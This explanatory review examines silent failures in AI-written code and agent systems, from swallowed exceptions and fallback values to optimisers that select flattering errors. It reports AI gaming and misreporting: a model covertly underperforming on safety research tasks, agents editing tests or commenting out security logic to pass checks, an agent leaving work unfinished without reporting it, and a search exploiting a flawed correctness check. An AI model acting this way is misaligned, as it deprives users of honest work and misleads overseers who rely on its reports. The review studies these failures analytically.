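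Deliberate, hidden underperformance differs from a swallowed exception, which requires no decision to withhold help. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), excerpted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. It also reported that the model's written reasoning sometimes showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user.

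### The training-reward hypothesis

Parris proposes that models hide errors because of how developers train them, and calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. A model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of code. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The hypothesis has four steps:

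1. The score depends heavily on whether the code runs and appears to work.
2. When something goes wrong during scoring, code that returns a plausible value scores better than code that stops with an error.
3. Training therefore strengthens the habit of catching errors and carrying on.
4. The model keeps the habit in real use, where a stop would have been better.

The first step has good support, at least for some models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba was trained with reinforcement learning that runs the model's code against unit tests. These are small programs that check whether a function gives the expected result. The report argues that most coding tasks suit this training method.

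Much depends on the second step, and it holds only under certain kinds of scoring. The average advantage of hiding an error can be written as

advantage = *p* × (*H* − *V*)

where *p* is the probability that the error occurs while the code is being scored, *H* is the score if the code hides it, and *V* is the score if the code lets it show. Suppose that a program has to cost 100 suppliers and one supplier's record is damaged. If the scorer only checks that the program finishes and produces a table, hiding the error earns full marks and stopping earns none. If a test compares every total with the right answer, both versions fail and hiding gains nothing. If a test requires the program to raise an exception for the damaged record, hiding loses marks. And if the scoring data contain no damaged records, *p* is 0 and training exerts no pressure either way.

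Strict unit tests therefore support the hypothesis less than loose tests do, or than human raters who glance at a program's output in a simple test environment. Parris is thinking mainly of the raters. Twiss's related explanation is that coding assistants learn from whether users accept their suggestions, and inexperienced users accept code that runs. Neither has data on how often *H* exceeds *V* when a commercial model is trained.

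There is better evidence that models exploit weak scoring in general. *LEGO-RL* (2026), an account of training coding agents, lists the shortcuts its developers found before they added defences. Agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and read the project's history, which could contain the solution, at rates of up to 20.5%. The developers then withheld the tests until grading and reverted any edits to them. Those defences would not remove a needless exception handler that hides errors in the program itself, because code with such a handler can pass every hidden test.

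*LEGO-RL* also describes a fallback value in its own training system. When a project's code did not build properly, the system could record a reward of 0, the same score a wrong answer earns, so an agent could be marked down for a fault in its environment. The fix was to stop the build and report the setup failure explicitly.

OpenAI's investigation of GPT-6 Astra bears on the third step. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that the gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one automated grader also favoured covert underperformance over an open refusal or a full attempt. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. Still, the episode shows that a grader can favour concealment over disclosure without its designers intending it, and that hidden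 behaviour can grow during this stage of training.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that models imitate human code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and traced many faults to bugs already present in public training code. Swallowed exceptions are common in such code, since the human files in AIRA's main comparison failed the exception check 185 times. But a model that copied this code faithfully would swallow exceptions about as often as people do, and AIRA found that AI did so more often. Imitation could still explain the excess if models learn disproportionately from short examples and tutorials, which tend to keep error handling simple, as the camera manual does when it turns unreadable input into 0.

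Missing context may also contribute. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often raised generic exceptions where specific ones were needed. The paper suggests that choosing the right exception requires knowledge of the whole application, which a model may lack when asked for a single function. A generic exception is still visible, but a programmer who wants to handle it has to catch almost everything, which can hide unrelated faults. A model that isn't shown what the caller does with errors may also write a catch-all handler as a precaution.

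Users sometimes ask for "robust" code or a script that "must not crash", and a handler that catches every error is an easy way to satisfy such a request. If developers make these requests of AI more often than they follow them in their own work, AI-written files will contain more of these handlers regardless of what the model learned in training. AIRA's comparison cannot rule this out because it matched the files but not the instructions used to produce them.

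The pressure may also come from a failing test. An agent that has to make the test pass can repair the fault, or it can catch the exception that the test exposed. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas cite, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic. As in the training-reward explanation, the code satisfies a check without doing the job, but here the check is part of the current task. If the test is the cause, the behaviour should largely disappear when the same model writes a new function with no failing test, while a habit from training should remain.

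Mehta identifies a broader tendency, called "action bias", to make changes even when none are needed. When Mehta had already fixed the bug, some agents edited the correct code instead of reporting that there was nothing to do. Mehta also found that when a model repeatedly failed the same task, its wrong patches closely resembled each other, which suggests that it consistently misread the task rather than making random errors. Both observations are consistent with GPT-5's answer in Twiss's test, and neither requires a learned habit of hiding errors. Action bias might itself come from training that rewards a finished answer over an honest refusal, so the two explanations can overlap.

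### The experiment that would decide

Studies of public code cannot separate these causes, because each would lead to more swallowed exceptions in the same files. Parris proposes comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further on human feedback. Some developers of open models publish both.

In a useful version of the study, researchers would ask each model to write functions that depend on something that can fail, such as a tariff table. They would then run the code with that dependency missing and count how often the caller receives an ordinary-looking value. They would not need the scanner or have to determine who wrote the code. They would also compare plain requests with requests for robust code, and include some tasks with a failing test.

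If imitation is the main cause, the base model's code should already hide errors at roughly the same rate as the final model's. If training rewards are the cause, the rate should rise during reinforcement learning, even under plain instructions and with no failing test present. If the wording of requests matters most, the rate should differ more between the two conditions than between the models. The causes may well combine, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes.

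The comparison has two difficulties. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so researchers would have to present the tasks as unfinished code to complete, and weaker results might reflect lower skill. Newer base models have also been trained on a good deal of AI-written code, so a habit that rewards produced in one generation could look like imitation in the next. A stricter experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks but score them differently. The first copy's code would be tested only in normal operation. The second copy's code would also be tested with a broken dependency, and would have to produce a visible error to pass. If the first copy then hid errors more often than the second on new tasks, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

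## How a hidden error passes from one component to the next

AI-written code that hides an error does little harm until another component acts on the value it returns. A wrong value or claim propagates at boundaries, the points where one program, model or agent passes its output to another. Code at a boundary usually checks only the form of what arrives, such as whether a field holds a number or a request returned a success status code. Most broken tool calls fail such a check because, as *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out, the service returns an error, times out or sends malformed data. A hidden error gets through because it arrives in an acceptable form.

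### Fallback values of the right type

In most programs each value has a type, such as number, text or time, and a fallback value of the right type passes any type check. This is how the tariff function's 0 enters the cost table. A fallback value can also replace a correct one. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case from a concert app that Meiklejohn develops with AI agents. Every minute, the app checks for scheduled concerts that should have started and marks them as live, which sends notifications and opens a chat.

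The app silently skipped any concert without a start time or venue coordinates. Of 684 scheduled concerts, 176 had no start time and 204 had no coordinates. An AI agent had earlier set out to look up every venue but left hundreds unfinished without reporting a problem, which led the app to skip concerts. The fix assumed New York time and a 7 PM start wherever those details were missing.

The next evening, the database contained two entries for one concert, because another AI tool had added a duplicate under a slightly different venue name. The original entry had a start time of 7:30 PM. The duplicate had no start time, so the app assumed 7 PM and marked the duplicate as live first. People who had signed up for the concert got no notification, and the chat opened on an entry with no attendees. Nothing flagged the assumed time, because 7 PM is an ordinary time for a concert to start.

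A setting can also have a plausible fallback. In a blog post about the personal-assistant agent, Wu (2026) describes three scheduled jobs that started without loading their settings and used a realistic placeholder instead of the owner's phone number. Their WhatsApp notifications failed for three days without leaving errors in the logs, while all 692 of the system's unit tests passed. The failure was discovered when the user asked why no alerts about new papers had arrived. A more obvious error would probably have gone unnoticed too, because a later search of the scripts found 51 places where the code sent a message and discarded whatever the sending command reported.

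### Errors that lose their cause

An error can cross several boundaries as an error and still become useless. Wu calls this dilution, and gives the example of an evening digest that failed two days running with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A server returns this general code when another server behind it has given a bad response. The system had stopped using its main model provider after repeated failures and switched to a backup, but the daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota. That explanation disappeared in three steps:

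1. The adapter, the program that talks to model providers, received a reply that contained the cause and wrapped it in a 502 error.
2. The proxy, the next program in line, kept the error's short description and never read the reply inside it.
3. The program that had requested the digest reduced the description to the code and its standard name.

Each step is reasonable on its own and common in everyday code. The alert reached the operator, but nothing in it pointed to the quota, so the failure still counts as silent. Wu's remedy is to require every layer to pass on the original cause. This matters more when the next component is a language model, which may treat whatever text it receives as meaningful.

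### Errors stored in a cache or a conversation

A cache is a store of earlier results that a program reuses to save time. A wrong value in the cache reaches every component that later reads it, often long after the faulty step has finished. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a gateway, a program that passes requests to several model providers and switches between them when one fails. To reduce network traffic, the gateway kept the histories of all current conversations in one shared cache.

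In Pandey and Singh's own test system, the gateway's score for preserving context was nearly perfect with five conversations running at once. With 100, it fell to about 28%, because simultaneous requests overwrote each other's histories and the backup model received fragments of other conversations. Every request still returned a success status code. The test system used a simulated provider, so the case shows how the fault occurs but not how common it is.

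In one reported bug, LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gave the same number to every tool call when a model made several at once. The receiving program then joined the inputs of separate calls into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation history. The error appeared only on the next turn, when the program sent the history back, and developers at first mistook it for a network fault.

An agent's conversation history works much like a cache because the model rereads it before each reply. In one of Wu's incidents, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. The alert was genuine but out of date, and the model had invented the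 advice.

### How a stray character became a "platform crisis"

The false report of a crisis at Hugging Face, also from Wu's study, began with a single malformed character. The system runs a nightly job that draws on about 290 saved notes. In the first stage, a model picks out points of interest, which the job stores in a cache. In the second stage, a model looks for connections between them and writes a digest for the user. The error passed through both stages:

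1. Text from a web page contained a surrogate, half of a two-part character code that has no meaning alone.
2. The job tried to put the text into a request to the first-stage model. The function that formats requests raised an exception partway through, which left the request incomplete.
3. The adapter rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". JSON is the format the request should have had.
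4. The job logged this message on standard output, the channel that programs use for results. Diagnostic messages belong on a separate channel, standard error.
5. The calling program collected everything on standard output and saved it in the cache as points of interest.
6. The second-stage model received these error messages with an instruction to find connections across fields. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
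7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The failure was visible until step 3, and the adapter's message was accurate. The failure became silent in steps 4 and 5, when the error message was treated as data. A text cache accepts any text, so later steps received no signal to stop. Wu suggests that the model described a platform crisis because that was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. This is plausible, but Wu reports no test of it, such as rerunning the second stage with different error messages.

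The most important repair was adding `>&2` to the logging command, which sends its messages to standard error, where the calling program does not collect them. Wu also made the job remove malformed characters and added prompt instructions not to invent facts. In the job that received these instructions and other safeguards, the kinds of unsupported claim Wu was targeting fell by 53% to 92%.

The study describes two more fabrications. In one, a weekly review job fell back to a simple text filter when its call to a model failed, but recorded the call as successful. The filter produced only leftover headings, yet the review looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the failure for weeks. In the other, the system gave a model an accurate list of the day's research papers relevant to the user's project, without explaining why they were there. The model inferred that the project had been released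 and announced a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log.

### Twenty-two incidents in one system

The system in Wu's study connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its settings and behaviour. Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached daily use, went undetected by the automated checks for a time, and ended in a full written analysis. Wu grouped them by the mechanism that hid the error, because the same mechanisms recurred in unrelated parts of the system.

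| Class | What goes wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The operating system behaves in a way the code does not expect | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An unusual character stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Design assumption | The code assumes a file location or input format that is wrong in practice | 4 | A model left out one line of its answer, which put every later field in the wrong place |
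| Swallowing and dilution | A component discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | The 502 alert |
| Fabrication | A model or script turns polluted input into a plausible false report | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Omission and blind spots | Somebody skips an operating step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

Wu gives a range of 13 hours to 60 days for detection latency, the time between the start of a silent failure and its discovery, although one outage in the study lasted nine hours. In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file whose name the system reserved for a control signal. Text in that file made the model answer every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies.

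In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive failed because macOS blocked scheduled jobs from using the drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. During that time, macOS was also blocking Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. Empty output could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the tool had no permission to look, the same ambiguity as in a tariff of 0.

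How long a fault stayed hidden depended more on where it was than on how complex the code was. Faults within one program surfaced quickly, while those between programs, or between the code and the operating system, lasted longest because no test ran there.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. Unit tests found almost none, but this is because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu later spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did. A daily review by a language model also found real faults, including two in its own code, but it wrongly reported a complete text as cut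 off.

### Why repairing the trigger is not enough

Nearly every incident in the study had three separate causes, which Wu calls the trigger, the amplifier, and the concealer. The trigger is the event that starts a failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. In the Hugging Face incident, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the log on the wrong channel. The concealer was arguably the lack of any check that the cache held real points from the notes.

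Repairing only the trigger does not work because new triggers keep appearing. If customs officials renumber a product and `tariff_rate` returns 0, the importer can correct the product code, but the function will return 0 again the next time the server goes down. But amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and the system's owner can change them.

Every recurrence in Wu's records followed a repair that fixed only the immediate trigger. In one case, a script used a Python module without importing it, and Wu corrected that script. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. Each raised an exception, but a handler caught it and let the script continue, so all eight skipped a new validation step while every test passed.

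The same pattern appeared in the concert app, where the feature that marks concerts as live broke seven times in thirteen days, by Meiklejohn's count. At first the server had no time-zone data, so lookups returned empty text and the app skipped every concert without logging anything. Five days later, a mismatch between text and time formats made the app's query return nothing, and no concert went live for two days. The missing coordinates and the duplicate entries caused later failures. Each repair dealt with the latest trigger, but the app still looked the same whether it was wrongly skipping concerts or had none to start. Meiklejohn describes this silence as the part "we never really solved".

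Meiklejohn required the AI agent to log its own mistakes, and 13 of the 64 incidents in the log involved a hidden or swallowed failure. No one independently checked the agent's classifications, so the proportion is only a rough estimate.

Repairs to amplifiers and concealers can cause new failures. Wu describes a shared function for retrying failed operations that was written to fix one silent failure. Because other scripts also used the function, it stopped twenty of them partway through without any notice, which was worse than the original fault.

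### What the system's own checks caught

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the existing checks could have caught them. The checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of 2. They missed 12 because they did not cover that aspect of the system at all. Wu also judged that the checks added after each incident would at least partly block the same kind of failure in future in 13 of the 15 cases.

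Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. This is reasonable, but the count of zero incidents caught in advance overstates the case, because any incident the checks had caught would not have entered the study. The figure of 13 is also a judgement about future failures, which may take a different form. Across the 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 times when an error signal failed to reach a person in a usable form. These failures continued at a roughly constant rate as the defences grew, each time in a new form.

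Turning a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code worked better. By June 2026, no failure covered by one of the system's 14 scans had recurred. But the study lasted eight weeks, so some scans had had little time to fail.

The checks could also fail silently. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For these, the program ran empty code and recorded a pass, because empty code raises no exception. This continued for months, until Wu deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed. Separately, the summary counted results marked "fail" but not those marked "error", so it could report that every rule held when some checks had crashed.

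All these figures come from one system with one human operator, so they help show how such failures happen but are weak evidence of how often they happen elsewhere. Wu and Claude classified the incidents together, and no independent rater checked their classifications. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu has published all 22 analyses, so others can check the paper's counts against them. The study necessarily omits failures that were still undetected when it ended, which may include the longest-lasting ones.

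### Omissions that pass between agents

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* covers more systems than Wu but a narrower kind of failure, security weaknesses in code that passes its tests. The researchers gave the same 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks (software packages for running agents) and collected 1,030 usable traces (records of what the agents did in each run). Automatic tools flagged 252 patches that passed the available tests but might be insecure, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. One researcher reviewed and classified every case, and a second independently classified 35. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

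Four of the frameworks divide the work between agents with different roles, such as planner, architect, engineer and reviewer. The other three use a single agent. For each multi-agent failure, the researchers identified the first role whose output showed the weakness. In 87 of 115 cases this was the planner or the architect, so the fault existed before any agent had written code, and a reviewer then failed to stop it.

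In one task, a program had to send users files they requested by name. The planner divided the job into reading the file and formatting the reply, but included no instruction to restrict users to the permitted folder. The engineer followed the plan and added the user's text to the folder's path unchanged, so a user could have typed a path to files outside that folder. The reviewer checked that the program did everything it was supposed to do and approved it.

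In most of Wu's incidents, a component lost an existing error signal. Here there was no signal, because a missing requirement does not raise an exception, so better error handling would not have helped. One of the later agents would have had to work out that the plan should have included a restriction. The study counted only weaknesses that survived into the final patch, so the reviewers' apparently poor record does not show how often they catch such weaknesses.

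The researchers sorted the failures into omissions, where a necessary protection is missing; inadequacies, where a protection exists but an attacker can bypass it; and introductions, where the agent's change adds a new weakness. Each rate below is the researchers' count divided by the number of runs they attempted, which was 600 with multi-agent frameworks and 450 with single-agent ones.

| Kind of failure | Multi-agent failures | Per 100 runs | Single-agent failures | Per 100 runs |
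|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 54 | 9.0 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Inadequacy | 20 | 3.3 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Introduction | 41 | 6.8 | 11 | 2.4 |
| All | 115 | 19.2 | 55 | 12.2 |

Single agents and multi-agent frameworks wrote incomplete protections, or inadequacies, about equally often per run. The paper reports these as shares of each group's failures, 29% for single agents and 17% for multi-agent frameworks. The multi-agent share is lower because those frameworks had more omissions and nearly three times the rate of introductions. Much of that excess came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which generate extra configuration files and project templates. Tests aimed at the original task may never run these files, and usually no role in the pipeline is responsible for checking them for security.

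In this sample, dividing the work and adding a reviewer did not lead to fewer silent failures. Part of the gap could exist because only patches that passed their tests could count as silent failures, so a framework whose patches passed more often had more chances to produce one. The researchers also chose the later tasks to fill out their categories, so the rates do not represent ordinary programming work.

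Different frameworks often made the same mistake. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. A likely reason is that all seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the planner and the reviewer were the same model with different instructions. The reviewer may overlook a requirement for the same reason the planner left it out. The study cannot confirm this, because the frameworks also shared their tasks and most of their prompts. Running the same frameworks with a different model as reviewer would help separate these explanations, and would also show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 still miss what GPT-4o-mini missed.

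## How optimisers select and enlarge hidden errors

Most programs use a wrong value in the same way as a right one. If one of three supplier costs is wrong, for example, their average is off by a third of that error. An optimiser, however, compares options and keeps the one with the best score, so an error that improves an option's score makes the optimiser more likely to pick that option. Errors that worsen a score usually drop out with the rejected option. The errors that reach the final plan are therefore mostly ones that made an option look better than it was.

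### A missing tariff and three suppliers

Suppose the importer needs 1,000 hose connectors and can buy them all from any of three suppliers. Supplier C's goods carry a $4 tariff per unit, but the tariff lookup fails and returns 0.

| Supplier | Price per unit | Tariff | True cost | Cost the optimiser receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | none | $10 | $10 |
| B | $11 | none | $11 | $11 |
| C | $9 | $4 | $13 | $9 |

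The solver, the part of the optimiser that carries out the search, assigns all 1,000 units to C, shows a total of $9,000 and reports the status "optimal". The status is correct, because no permitted plan costs less according to the numbers supplied. A would have filled the order for $10,000, so the plan appears to save $1,000. The importer then pays $13,000, which is $3,000 more than A would have charged.

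The optimiser chooses C whenever C's tariff appears to be less than $1, so a change from $1.01 to $0.99 moves the whole order from A to C. Its plan understates the bill by $4,000 because it places the whole order with C, the supplier whose tariff lookup failed. If the importer always split its orders equally among the three suppliers, the failed lookup would understate the bill by about $1,333 and would not affect what the importer bought.

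An error in the other direction would leave the choice unchanged. If the lookup returned 40 instead of 4, C would appear to cost $49 and the optimiser would choose A. The bill would match the plan's $10,000, so the importer would have no reason to examine C's tariff. The wrong rate would matter only if C became the cheapest supplier, say by cutting its price to $5. C's true cost would then be $9, but the optimiser would still choose A. The importer would overpay by $1,000, and no invoice would reveal it.

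Buyers are therefore more likely to discover one kind of error than the other. They would learn of the missing tariff from the customs bill, although only after placing the order. If an error led them to reject the goods, they would have no customs bill from which to discover it.

### The optimiser's curse

Even honest estimates cause a milder form of this problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is right on average. For supplier costs, the argument has three steps:

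1. The winner's estimated cost is never higher than the estimated cost of the truly cheapest supplier, since otherwise that supplier would have won.
2. If the estimates are right on average, the estimated cost of the truly cheapest supplier averages out at its true cost.
3. On average, then, the winner's estimated cost is no higher than the lowest true cost, while the winner's true cost is at least that high.

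The importer should therefore expect to pay at least as much as the plan shows, and more if errors sometimes decide which supplier wins. The gap between the planned and actual cost grows with the number of options. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best estimate will be too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average, rising to 1.54 with ten options.

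Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, adjusting less reliable estimates more. This works for ordinary uncertainty, such as in a freight price forecast, where a business can measure the typical error, but it works less well for silent failures. A fallback of 0 can only lower a cost, so the errors don't average out, and nothing marks the failed row as less reliable.

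A longer list of suppliers also gives the optimiser more failed lookups to select from. If each lookup fails independently 1% of the time, a list of 3 suppliers has about a 3% chance of containing at least one failure, and a list of 100 has about a 63% chance. A failure changes the order only if the supplier is cheap enough without its tariff. If the whole tariff table is down, every rate is 0, and the suppliers with the highest duties gain most.

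### Generated models that solve the wrong problem

The supplier calculation assumes that the optimisation model is correct and one input is wrong. An optimisation model is the set of decisions, objective and constraints that a solver works on. Businesses can now ask a language model to write one from a plain-language description. The resulting code may omit a constraint that the business needs, yet still run and return a feasible plan, meaning one that satisfies every constraint in the code.

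Like a missing tariff, a missing constraint can make a plan look cheaper than it is. Removing a constraint can give the solver more plans to choose from and takes none away, so the lowest available cost either stays the same or falls. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from retail planning. A correct model of perishable stock states that a shop has no old stock at the start. If the code leaves this out, the solver can serve customers from unlimited old stock that nobody paid for. The total cost falls to nearly zero, and the solver reports "optimal".

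To measure how often generated models are wrong, Lian and colleagues wrote 190 retail problems in which rules about shelf life, storage, substitution and delivery times interact. They counted a model as correct if its lowest cost was within 0.01% of a hand-written reference model's. The table shows results for the two strongest language models, both when they wrote the code directly and when they used the full ReLoop system. ReLoop makes the language model work in stages, returns the solver's errors to it, and tests the finished model for missing parts.

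| Language model | Feasible, direct | Correct, direct | Feasible, ReLoop | Correct, ReLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 100.0% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | 97.4% | 5.8% |

The widely cited gap of 90 percentage points between the shares of feasible and correct optimisation models comes from DeepSeek's direct results. Near misses explain little of this gap, because allowing a 1% tolerance raises DeepSeek's share of correct models only to 3.7%. A language model has to be fairly capable to fail silently at this task. Without help, three smaller language models almost never wrote code that produced a feasible plan, so nearly all their failures were visible.

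ReLoop raised the number of correct models, but raised the number of feasible ones more. For Claude, the gap between the two grew from about 50 points to 69. Some problems that had failed visibly now produced a plausible but wrong plan, which may be worse for a business that would have noticed the failure. According to Lian and colleagues, most of the remaining wrong models were internally consistent descriptions of a different problem.

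The 90-point figure is the extreme, rather than typical. The 190 problems are 38 designs with five sets of numbers each, so a language model that misunderstands one design can fail five times. Lian and colleagues also chose interacting constraints because language models handle them badly. On MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing set of shorter problems, the gaps were about 24 points for Claude and 34 for DeepSeek. Newer language models may do better on both sets.

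In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review and correct its own optimisation code for up to three rounds. It fixed 66.7% of the errors that stopped the code or made the problem infeasible, but only 21.4% of those that produced a wrong answer. Wrong answers may be harder to repair because the code returns an ordinary number, with no error message or infeasible status for the model to work from.

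A fallback value can also remove part of an optimisation model. One version of the instructions for the retail problems has the language model read the list of permitted substitutions with a command that returns an empty list if the field is missing. This works for a shop that allows no substitutions, but a misspelt field name would also return an empty list, and the solver would then plan as if no product could replace another. The plan would cost more than necessary, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

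### When the right total comes from the wrong model

Comparing the lowest cost with a known answer, as Lian and colleagues did, can miss errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ORGEval* that two different optimisation models may produce the same optimal value with one set of data and different values with another. If generated code omits supplier A's limit of 5,000 units, the omission has no effect on an order for 1,000. If somebody reuses the code to order 6,000, it could assign supplier A more units than the limit allows.

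Such cases are common enough to inflate reported accuracy. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had specialists label 6,292 optimisation models written by AI. Among those that matched the reference value, up to 31.1% still contained a structural error, depending on the language model. Typical errors include turning "exactly two" into "at most two", or allowing fractions of something that comes only in whole units. Li and Hai (2026) note in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that the reference answers can also be wrong. Some correct models therefore count as failures, which lowers measured accuracy.

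Checking the mathematics instead of the code can also miss errors. Language models often write the formulas first and then the program, and a manager or analyst is more likely to check the formulas. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the two across 3,034 problems with generators of six sizes. Before any repair, the formulas and code matched in 43.2% of outputs, and 25.2% of outputs were both matched and correct. The outputs not counted as matching include some that the checking program could not decide, but it proved a mismatch in 1,905. In those cases, anyone who approved the formulas would have approved a different problem from the one the solver solved.

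A model can also be correct in isolation but respond wrongly when conditions change. *OptiLoop* (2026) tested generated optimisation programs that must coordinate with others by responding to outside signals. When each program was checked only on its own, 66.0% of results matched the correct objective value. Adding diagnosis and repair based on how the programs responded to coordination raised this to 80.0%, and the full system reached 93.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used 40 scenarios, but the increase shows that some programs passed their individual checks and then responded wrongly in use.

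### Solvers written for speed

Many planning tasks, such as ordering deliveries or assigning drivers to shifts, have far too many possible arrangements to check one by one. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write programs for 100 such problems and ran the programs on 4,577 sets of data. Each model used three methods: writing the whole search in Python, describing the problem in Python for an established solver called OR-Tools, and describing it for the same solver in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints.

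The researchers counted how many programs returned an answer in the required format within 256 seconds, and how many of those answers passed an independent check. The table shows the share of those answers that passed when the prompt asked only for a correct program.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python alone | 60.9% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 83.9% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
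| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 88.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

Python alone was the most likely to return a well-formed wrong answer. Some of these answers were valid arrangements but not the best ones, because the handwritten search was only approximate. An established solver removes most of that risk, and MiniZinc rejects some badly formed models before the solver starts. But MiniZinc programs returned far fewer answers. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52.2% of all cases correctly with MiniZinc and 70.2% with Python and OR-Tools, so a business would have to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer.

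With OR-Tools, most wrong answers came from misreading the problem. The researchers examined 750 cases from the 12 problems that produced most of the errors of the main type. In 38% of these cases, the language model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In another 10%, it had misread a zero or negative number used as a marker in the data, for example by taking it to mean that no route existed. A tariff of 0 could be misread in the same way.

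Wang and colleagues then added advice on making the programs faster. The typical speed-up was only 1.03 to 1.12 times, and many programs became slower. Accuracy barely changed for the two stronger models, but for DeepSeek with OR-Tools, the share of returned answers that passed the check fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

One cause was an unverified bound, a limit that the language model adds to shorten the search. If the model limits a delivery schedule to eight hours when the best one takes nine, the solver excludes the best schedule and may report another as optimal. Such bounds did not lower average accuracy for the stronger models, whose bounds were usually valid, but DeepSeek's were more often invalid.

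The researchers also had to forbid hidden fallbacks to keep their comparison fair. Without this rule, language models put the call to OR-Tools inside an exception handler that passed difficult cases to a simple Python search. The models also added time limits, which would have cut searches short without alerting the caller. In a business, either change could produce a worse plan on the days when the planning problem was hardest.

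### Flaws in the scoring code

An error in the code that scores a search system's candidates affects every comparison. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had this problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system kept the fastest kernels that passed a check for correct results, and Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Outside programmers soon found that a kernel with one of the largest reported gains was slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

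A search can exploit such a flaw even if no candidate was designed to. Suppose that one kernel in 1,000 triggers the flaw and gets a better score than any kernel could without it. A search through 5,000 independent candidates has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one such kernel, and will rank it first. A programmer who wrote and tested a single kernel would probably not notice the flaw.

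An implausibly good result, such as a hundredfold speed-up or a year of retail stock at almost no cost, can be a useful warning of an error. The importer's $9,000 price does not look suspicious, because it is only 10% below the next best price.

### Moonwell: a dollar price for a $2,200 asset

The search for flattering errors can also take place outside the system that contains them, as it did after the wrong-unit price at Moonwell. Moonwell is a lending service on public blockchains, where users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of it and taking some of the collateral at a discount. Traders run bots that continuously watch for these opportunities, using prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to the blockchain.

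One form of collateral was cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. To price it in dollars, the oracle had to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a new configuration used the ratio alone. The oracle therefore priced an asset worth roughly $2,200 at about $1.12.

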